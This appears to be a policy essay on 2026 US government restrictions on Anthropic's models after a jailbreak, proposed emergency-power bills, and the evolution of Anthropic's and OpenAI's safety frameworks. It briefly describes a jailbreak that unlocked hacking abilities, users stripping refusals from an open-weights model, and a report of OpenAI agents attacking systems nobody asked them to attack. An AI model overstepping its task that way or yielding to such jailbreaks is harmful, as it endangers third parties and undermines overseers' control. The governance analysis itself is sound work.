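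The geographical reach is even harder to defend, because a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is an odd basis for cutting off a programmer in Canada. The department could reply that people could easily evade a ban limited to a few countries by disguising their accounts, but that argument would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any online service.

### The evidence for the danger

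The government had a serious concern that if a jailbreak gave the public the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, foreign intelligence services could use them too. Despite its legal doubts, Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the finding of a diversion risk some factual basis. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that on the day Lutnick withdrew the order, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

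But officials published little about this particular jailbreak. Bloomberg, whose reporters saw a copy of Lutnick's letter, reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence. It added that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix the flaws.

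Anthropic later ran the same tasks on weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders could repeat the test, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already signed an open letter supporting the company.

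Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all leading developers, since nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. That is a good objection to recalling a model over any jailbreak at all. But Anthropic agrees that a jailbreak that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities would be far more serious, and the objection has less force against a recall over one of those.

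To tell the two apart, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have begun drafting a severity scale. It would score how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. The scale would give officials a basis for deciding when to act, but companies that sell models are writing it.

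Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. When a Democrat asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government makes its own assessments, and pointed to CAISI. Anthropic claims that CAISI also thought highly of the original safeguards, which would weaken Kessler's defense if true.

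Some observers suspected that the administration was acting on a grudge, since it had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year during a dispute over limits on military use of its models. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reports that a federal court later struck down the blacklisting. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record as "slim". That case concerned a different department and doesn't prove that the June letter was retaliation. But officials who publish no evidence can't dispel such a suspicion, even when it is wrong.

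### Trigger, review and end date

The June order does badly on nearly all six questions. Its trigger was an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence would get the models. Rival governments will always want the most capable American models, so an official could find such a risk in almost any major release.

Lutnick's department decided alone, and Kessler told the hearing that these letters don't need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first.

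The order had no independent review beforehand and little afterwards. Anthropic could negotiate, which it did, or apply for a licence from the department that had imposed the requirement. The 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action, so a challenger mainly has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June. Its complaint argued that the order went beyond the 2018 Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, apparently before any court had ruled on his authority.

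The licence requirement applied "until further notice", with no published conditions for lifting it. It ended after 18 days because the two sides reached a deal. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that nobody had explained which changes or assurances persuaded officials. The public learned of the order only because Anthropic announced it and journalists obtained the letter.

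The order left Anthropic's other models alone, but it set no minimum protections for customers. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that businesses that depended on Fable 5 got no notice and had no say. The withdrawal letter doesn't guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal if the department acts again.

### OpenAI's request and the threat of another letter

On 26 June OpenAI announced that it would release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at first. It had shown the government what the model could do, and the government had asked for the limit. OpenAI had also given the government the partners' names. The company described the limit as a short-term step towards wider release within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

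Such a request is milder than an order, but it leaves even less to review. The government needs no legal finding to make it, and a customer who loses access can hardly ask a court to cancel what the developer agreed to. OpenAI also had a strong reason to agree, since it had just seen the government take a competitor's models offline.

The executive order of 2 June disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models. Lawyers at Spencer Fane see a conflict between this disclaimer and the letter sent ten days later, and argue that the threat of such letters makes the voluntary framework coercive in practice. Strictly, the disclaimer limits only what the order's section on frontier models authorises, and another section preserves departments' existing powers. Even so, the letter would have surprised a developer who relied on the disclaimer.

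At the July hearing, a Democrat asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. He answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's pathway. No second letter of this kind to an AI developer appears to be public. The first may have made others unnecessary, in which case counting letters would understate the power's effect. The new commitments also cover Anthropic's future models, so a dispute over one jailbreak has given the government continuing influence over the company's releases.

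### Two proposals for a dedicated emergency power

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to stop dangerous releases. Earlier in the week of the order, it had proposed a legal power to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. It objected that the June order did not follow a transparent, fair process.

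In July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create such a process. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in a House committee. Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own confidential draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The main terms of both bills appear in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) and in two articles on the leak, Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

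| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Urgency | The risk must be present or impending | The risk must be foreseeable and imminent |
| Who blocks the model | The commerce secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
| When a court is involved | Afterwards, if the developer challenges the order | Beforehand |
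| Outside evaluators | Need a licence from the department | Register and certify themselves |
| Evaluator who finds an imminent risk | Must alert the secretary within 72 hours | Must alert the department within 72 hours |
| State laws on frontier AI safety | Largely overridden | Largely overridden, and states may not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Unlike the June order, orders under the FRONTIER Act would have end dates. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, and it would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a full written finding and expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. Each order would have to give its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Congress would receive every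 order, plus a report twice a year. Breaking an order could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day.

If this bill had been law on 12 June, Lutnick would have had to find that Fable 5 threatened a catastrophe before acting that evening. He would also have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. He would have struggled to defend the order at a hearing with the public evidence, which showed a few minor vulnerabilities. Even so, a provisional order could have lasted until 27 July, almost four weeks longer than the real one.

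Anthropic's argument about weaker models would have been of limited use under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in similar form, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't use that exclusion just by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The developer could still argue that the help was publicly available, or that such small flaws could never do harm on that scale.

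Under Anthropic's draft, Lutnick would have had to prepare a detailed case and convince a judge before Fable 5 went offline. The judge would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. Because the evidence was so weak, the model would probably have stayed available throughout.

That would have been a better result in June, if Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right. It would be a worse one if a model were helping somebody make a biological weapon, because the harm could happen while the department was still writing its petition. A mistaken shutdown is expensive, but officials can reverse it within weeks, and they could not reverse an epidemic. This favours letting the secretary act first, as long as the order expires soon and a court can overturn it.

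Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that the court must consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get an order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits. If he is right, evaluators will have a commercial reason not to find the problems they are supposed to report within 72 hours.

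Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and on models that escape control, but he considers it the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious government that has targeted it. This plausibly explains the court requirement, and the motive isn't unreasonable after June. But as a result, the draft guards against one kind of abuse much more carefully than against the dangers the power is meant to address. The change from "significant" risk in Anthropic's June proposal to "imminent" risk in the draft adds to this imbalance.

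An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes a fuller reply from Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wants in law. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz replied that Cimino was fixing details and had not acknowledged the draft's central problem.

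Competing bills address the same subject. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July, would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). In September, Gold reported that her sources thought only a Senate bill that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still preparing had a chance of passing before 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026).

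Even a new law might leave the export-control route open. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but in June Lutnick cited diversion to foreign military intelligence instead. He could send the same letter again and argue that the Act didn't apply. Anthropic's draft, as Stanciuc describes it, would stop agencies other than the Commerce Department from suspending a model, but the June letter came from Commerce.

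## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic decides whether to hold back its own models under a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision. No judge takes part, whereas Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to persuade a judge before it could block a model.

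Anthropic published the policy in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026. In 2023 it promised to keep its safeguards even if a rival's were weaker, but in October 2024 it reserved the right to lower them in that case. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause until a dangerous model had adequate safeguards, and it now promises to delay only in two situations that depend on what rivals do.

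### The 2023 pledge and its emergency exception

Anthropic (2023) loosely modelled its original policy on the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow when handling dangerous organisms. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) matched a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Anthropic would have to protect such a model against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers before training it. Before release, leading experts would have to try and fail to get dangerous help from it.

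Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

Anthropic measured a model's danger against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, so a model's level could fall if dangerous information became more widely available. A footnote excluded other companies' language models from this baseline. Anthropic wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and it wrote that a catastrophic risk from its own model would not be acceptable just because another company's model posed one too.

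The policy had one exception, for "a situation of extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state or other clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, in a case where AI could help to stop the threat. Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in such an emergency, but only in consultation with governments. It would also make its case in public as far as possible.

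This trigger was very narrow, and a competitor with poor filters wouldn't have met it. The rest of the clause was looser. Anthropic had to consult governments but didn't need their consent, and the clause set no end date and no minimum level of safeguards. An exception for an existential catastrophe may need that much flexibility, but the clause would have been a poor model for exceptions in more ordinary situations.

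### The footnote of October 2024

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the duty to pause and described it in more detail. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic could use simpler measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights if it couldn't secure them against theft. It would also stop training any model of similar or greater ability until the security was in place.

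A footnote to the paragraph on changing the policy set out a new position on rival developers. If one passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, because its model would add little to the danger. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

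An ordinary company could now trigger the exception, even if no catastrophe was imminent. Instead of consulting governments, Anthropic now had to lobby one government. The footnote set no limit on how far Anthropic could lower its safeguards, so Anthropic could in principle have used a small gap in a rival's protections to justify a large gap in its own.

The main text also had a smaller loophole. To pass the ASL-3 test for release, Anthropic had to show that attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increased their abilities "relative to other available tools". Unlike the 2023 baseline, this wording didn't expressly exclude other companies' models, so a rival's unprotected model could arguably count as an available tool.

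Anthropic also narrowed a requirement by ordinary amendment, without invoking any exception, just as the requirement came into use. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the month in which Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards, and it no longer required ASL-3 security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's explanation, which may well be right, was that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this.

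### Company plans and industry recommendations

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Nine months later, version 3.0 (2026) replaced that commitment with two lists. The first is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second is what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, which Anthropic doesn't promise to do unilaterally.

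Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the division:

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of rivals | What it recommends for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain ASL-3 safeguards or better | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
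| A model replaces the rare experts needed to design new ones | Apply safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and advise governments on detection and response | Make the same case for well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
| Misaligned AI systems could sabotage important work | Publish the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring, and the overall risk | Argue strongly that the systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
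| AI automates AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test the models' behaviour and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a case that covers state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models' own goals |

Anthropic's own plans are not all equally binding. It firmly commits to maintaining its ASL-3 safeguards or equally robust ones. For the more advanced dangers, much of its plan comes from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of projects that it can change and doesn't treat as hard commitments. It has met some of these goals, including developing an internal method of finding jailbreaks that is at least as good as its outside bounty hunters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the completion of that goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

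The difference between the lists matters most for future models. Anthropic has written that it may go ahead with less protection than it believes the world needs. This is unusually candid, but it is a much weaker promise than the one Anthropic made in 2023.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Appendix A contains the remaining promises about rivals. Two of its three scenarios concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automated research.

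- "Anthropic in the lead" applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it can.
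- "General upleveling" applies if one competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of the promises to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That situation worried Anthropic enough to rewrite the policy, so the omission is deliberate. It also reverses the default in the competitor clause. The 2024 footnote required Anthropic to keep its safeguards unless it could point to a dangerous rival, whereas Appendix A leaves it free to proceed unless it has clear or strong evidence about every relevant rival. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack enough information to tell which scenario applies.

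The question became practical in November 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not itself met the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain.

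Anthropic probably isn't required to delay under either scenario, even if a highly capable model is imminent. Its chief executive wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that AI was starting to build better AI across the industry, which makes it hard to find clear evidence that no competitor is close. He also described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and added that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Given these incidents, it would be hard to find strong evidence that every competitor has its risks contained.

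### Risk Reports and the approval of the Board and Trust

Outside Appendix A, the policy relies mainly on disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must assess the absolute risk left after safeguards, whether Anthropic has crossed its thresholds, and whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. It must also explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic may redact the public version, but at least 200 employees must be able to read the full text.

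Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and then inform the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that appoints some of the directors. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the report.

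This is the strongest part of the current policy because someone other than the executives who want to release the model has to agree, and Anthropic has to publish the reasons. Anthropic also has to renew its argument every three to six months, which is better protection than the 2024 footnote offered.

The timing is less satisfactory, because the reports follow a calendar rather than model releases. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy requires the board and the Trust to approve only the Risk Report. They could therefore receive the argument after the model is in use. The policy also doesn't define a "major" role, and the executives who draft the argument will usually be the first to judge how much it depends on rivals.

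It is unclear whether Anthropic has ever used this procedure. It probably didn't need to in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models in the summer. The report's case on misalignment consists of claims about Anthropic's own systems, such as that they are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Anthropic also judged the catastrophic risk from automated research to be low, so it had little reason to bring up its rivals.

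METR, an outside evaluator, largely agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the report and other confidential data. METR accepted that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact the review, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

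### A rival's unsafe model under each version

Suppose a rival releases a model that can guide a biology graduate through making a known biological weapon, and users get past its filters within an hour. Suppose also that Anthropic has a model with the same ability, but its filters need three more months of work.

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic waits until its model has the ASL-3 safeguards it needs. The rival's model doesn't count towards the baseline. The emergency exception doesn't apply either, because a careless company is not a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. If Anthropic thought the exception did apply, it would have to consult governments before loosening any restrictions.

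Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic may not have to finish its filters before releasing the model. The rival has passed the threshold without equivalent safeguards, and the footnote applies if this poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its requirements, release the model with unfinished filters, admit that AI has become more dangerous, and ask the US government for regulation. It could also keep its safeguards, since the footnote permits a reduction but does not require one.

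Under version 3.4, Anthropic waits again, unless its existing filters work equally well on the new model. It has promised to maintain ASL-3 safeguards for this kind of danger whatever its rivals do, so the current text is stricter than the 2024 one for a known biological weapon.

The result changes if both models can replace the handful of specialists who could design a new pathogen. Anthropic believes that developers should then be able to withstand well-funded attackers, which would probably require security close to the second-highest of the five levels defined by the think tank RAND. Its own plan requires only safeguards as strong as ASL-3, applied more widely. Anthropic could release the model without the better security if it disclosed the gap in its next Risk Report. If it defended the release mainly by pointing to the rival, the board and the Trust would have to approve that report.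 The 2023 policy would have required Anthropic, in the same position, to stop until it had defined the next safety level and put the necessary security in place.

The rival's carelessness matters again if the models are also good enough at AI research to count as highly capable. Anthropic would then no longer be clearly ahead, and not all of its competitors would still have strong safety measures, so a single reckless company would have released Anthropic from both of its promises to delay.

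### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer stops to add safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the developer that stopped will lose its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded in the policy that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

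The argument is reasonable, but the 2024 footnote already dealt with much of the problem by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without any. Anthropic needed a new policy only if it feared having to stop even when no rival had crossed a threshold carelessly.

Anthropic (2026) gave a reason for that fear when it announced version 3. It had put ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, but doubted that any company could meet the higher levels alone. RAND itself describes its top security level, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible", and reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by the time models became this dangerous, but US politics had moved towards competitiveness instead. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet,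 but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

If a requirement is impossible to meet, a developer that keeps it must pause indefinitely. Whether that is a fault in the requirement depends on how dangerous the models are. Someone who believes that a model is too dangerous to exist without strong security will see the pause as the rule's intended result.

Another reason for the change is that a company that must stop when it crosses a threshold has a motive to conclude that it hasn't crossed it, especially when the tests leave room for doubt, as they often do. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't easily argue that the risk is low. But those results don't prove that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial was also ambiguous.

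Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. It acknowledged on its policy updates page that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would have liked (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, so in this case the doubt didn't lead it to do less.

In November, Anthropic declared the revised threshold met on the basis of expectations alone, when doing so would not trigger an automatic pause. That fits the theory that companies are more honest about thresholds when the consequences for them are milder. But Anthropic's models had also improved a great deal since February, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose such things. METR had also published its doubts about the July models five days before the declaration, so Anthropic was not the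 first to raise concerns, even under the softer policy.

Anthropic also revised the threshold twice in five months. The February version referred to a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Anthropic clarified this in April and narrowed it in July, excluding the case where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors keep the overall pace of progress constant. There are good technical reasons for such changes, since nobody has measured automated research before, but the same definition also determines when Appendix A applies.

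### How binding was the old pledge?

*responsible scaling policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, expects some readers to be upset that the company has moved away from hard commitments. It argues that these readers misread the earlier versions, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

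The first half of this is right. Since 2023 the board has been able to change the policy after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic wrote in the original text that it expected regular updates. The second half fits the 2024 footnote much better than the 2023 policy, whose emergency exception concerned a bad actor and an imminent catastrophe. The 2023 policy said a rival's dangerous model was no excuse, so a reader could fairly have concluded that Anthropic would keep its safeguards when others didn't.

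*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also describes the original pledge as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. It credits frameworks of this kind with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. So the pledge had influence well beyond Anthropic, even though the company could withdraw it. Anthropic now meets its duties under those laws partly through a separate compliance document, which leaves it freer to rewrite the voluntary policy.

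The two accounts are compatible. The old policy bound Anthropic quite tightly while it was in force, but nothing outside the company required Anthropic to keep it. Breaking the policy would have been embarrassing, but Anthropic could amend it with a board decision and a blog post. Such a commitment is most useful in small conflicts, such as when a team wants to release a model three weeks before the filters are ready, and least reliable when complying would mean losing the company's place in the industry.

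### The November 2026 statement and the training delay

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, released a statement criticising the company. According to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the statement highlighted Anthropic's risk-taking and the severe risks of its AI development, and by 24 November it had more than 1,000 signatories, including winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal.

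Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause almost nine months earlier, so anyone who accuses it of taking risks has a fair point. It is harder to know whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise in a close race, and signatures from eminent people don't settle that question. Had it kept the 2023 text, it might have paused, or it might have amended the policy in the week the pause was due. Rewriting the policy early at least let outsiders object before a dangerous model was waiting for release.

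Twelve days later, Amodei (2026) defended the company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. But he wrote that developers must slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

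Anthropic had also begun to slow its own development. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, for its next model until at least January. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up.

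Anthropic slowed down without a law or an agreement among its rivals, so it is too simple to describe it as a company that won't slow down unless everybody does. But the delay also weakens Anthropic's claim that it can't commit to such steps alone. A delay of a month or two sets a company back far less than an open-ended one, so Anthropic could have made a narrower promise, such as a pause of limited length whenever it crosses a threshold without the safeguards it recommends to others.

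Amodei presented Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. Since version 3.1, the policy has expressly left the company free to pause in any circumstances, and the company is equally free to resume. Under the 2023 text, a pause was to last until the safeguards were ready. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can restart training in January without first showing that it has fixed the problems that made it stop, unless one of the Appendix A scenarios applies.

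## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still has a clause on competitors, in section 4.3 ("Marginal risk"), although Anthropic replaced its own footnote on rivals in February 2026. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, had no such clause. Goldman and Kahn (2025) noted in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model posing more than a "medium" risk.

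### What section 4.3 requires

Before lowering any safeguards because of a rival, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that another leading developer has developed or released a model at the High or Critical level without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. The framework doesn't define "rigorously confirm", and nobody outside the company has to agree that OpenAI has done so.

OpenAI's announcement of the framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only models that a rival releases, but the clause also covers models that a rival has built and not released. Thieves might steal an unreleased model, or it might escape its developer's control, but ordinary criminals can't log in and use it. OpenAI would therefore find it harder to argue that such a model had made OpenAI's safeguards less useful.

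OpenAI may then adjust its safeguards only in the area where the rival's model is dangerous. A rival's careless biology model is no excuse for weaker protection against hacking. Three more conditions apply:

- OpenAI must assess that the change doesn't "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making the change. It doesn't have to name the rival or list the safeguards it is dropping.
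- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to validate this claim. The clause doesn't specify whether the public, a regulator or somebody else should receive the information.

The clause has no end date or review schedule. The last condition partly makes up for this, because if a rival improved its protections, OpenAI would have to improve its own to keep them stronger. But if the rival withdrew its model, there would be nothing left to compare, and the clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore the protections it had dropped.

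### Rivals' models in the ordinary assessment

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using section 4.3. Under section 4.2, when the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers how capable the model is, what harm it could do, how well the safeguards work, and the "baseline risk from other deployments". To assess this baseline risk, the group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with any public evidence of how those companies protect them.

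None of the conditions in section 4.3 applies to this review. The group doesn't have to rigorously confirm anything or check that OpenAI remains more protective than the rival, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce that a rival's model influenced the result. OpenAI promises in the framework to publish its reasoning behind major releases, which should mention a rival's model if it was decisive. However, OpenAI may summarise or redact what it publishes to protect safety or its intellectual property.

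The baseline could also make the group stricter, for instance if attackers could combine OpenAI's model with a rival's. A rival's release can't easily lower the danger rating of OpenAI's model, at least in biology, because the High threshold there uses a fixed comparison. It compares the help a novice gets from the model with the help available from 2021 tools, which predate today's chatbots. The release can still affect how much protection OpenAI considers sufficient once its model reaches that threshold.

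The word "sufficient" has no fixed meaning in the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a generally favourable online review from April 2025, says that the parts on safeguards specify no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This also undermines section 4.3. If OpenAI never stated how safe a model had to be, outsiders can't tell when it has lowered the requirement. The company could, in good faith, judge weaker protections sufficient.

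### Who decides

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. It appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who decides when the group can't. Leadership can also decide without the group, since the framework expressly denies the group the ability to "filibuster".

A committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions, but it doesn't have to approve a change under section 4.3 in advance. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and they can report suspected violations. The group can choose to consult independent experts.

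It is also unclear who would do the underlying work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### A worked example: a free model with no protection

Suppose in March 2027 a rival publishes the weights of a model that can guide somebody with basic training through making a known pathogen. Users remove its refusals within a day. OpenAI sells access to a model of similar ability, but makes customers prove their identity before they can ask about advanced virology. Universities find the identity check tiresome and start switching to the free model. OpenAI wants to drop the check but keep its other two protections, refusals and monitoring.

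OpenAI first has to confirm how dangerous the rival's model is. It can download the model and run the tests it uses on its own models, which cover five stages from the idea for a weapon to its release. These tests are quick, but they measure knowledge better than success in the laboratory. A trial with novices would be more convincing but could take months. A government testing body or a university could also download the model and repeat either kind of test.

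Showing that the rival lacks comparable safeguards is easy in this case. Anybody with the right hardware can demonstrate that the refusals come off.

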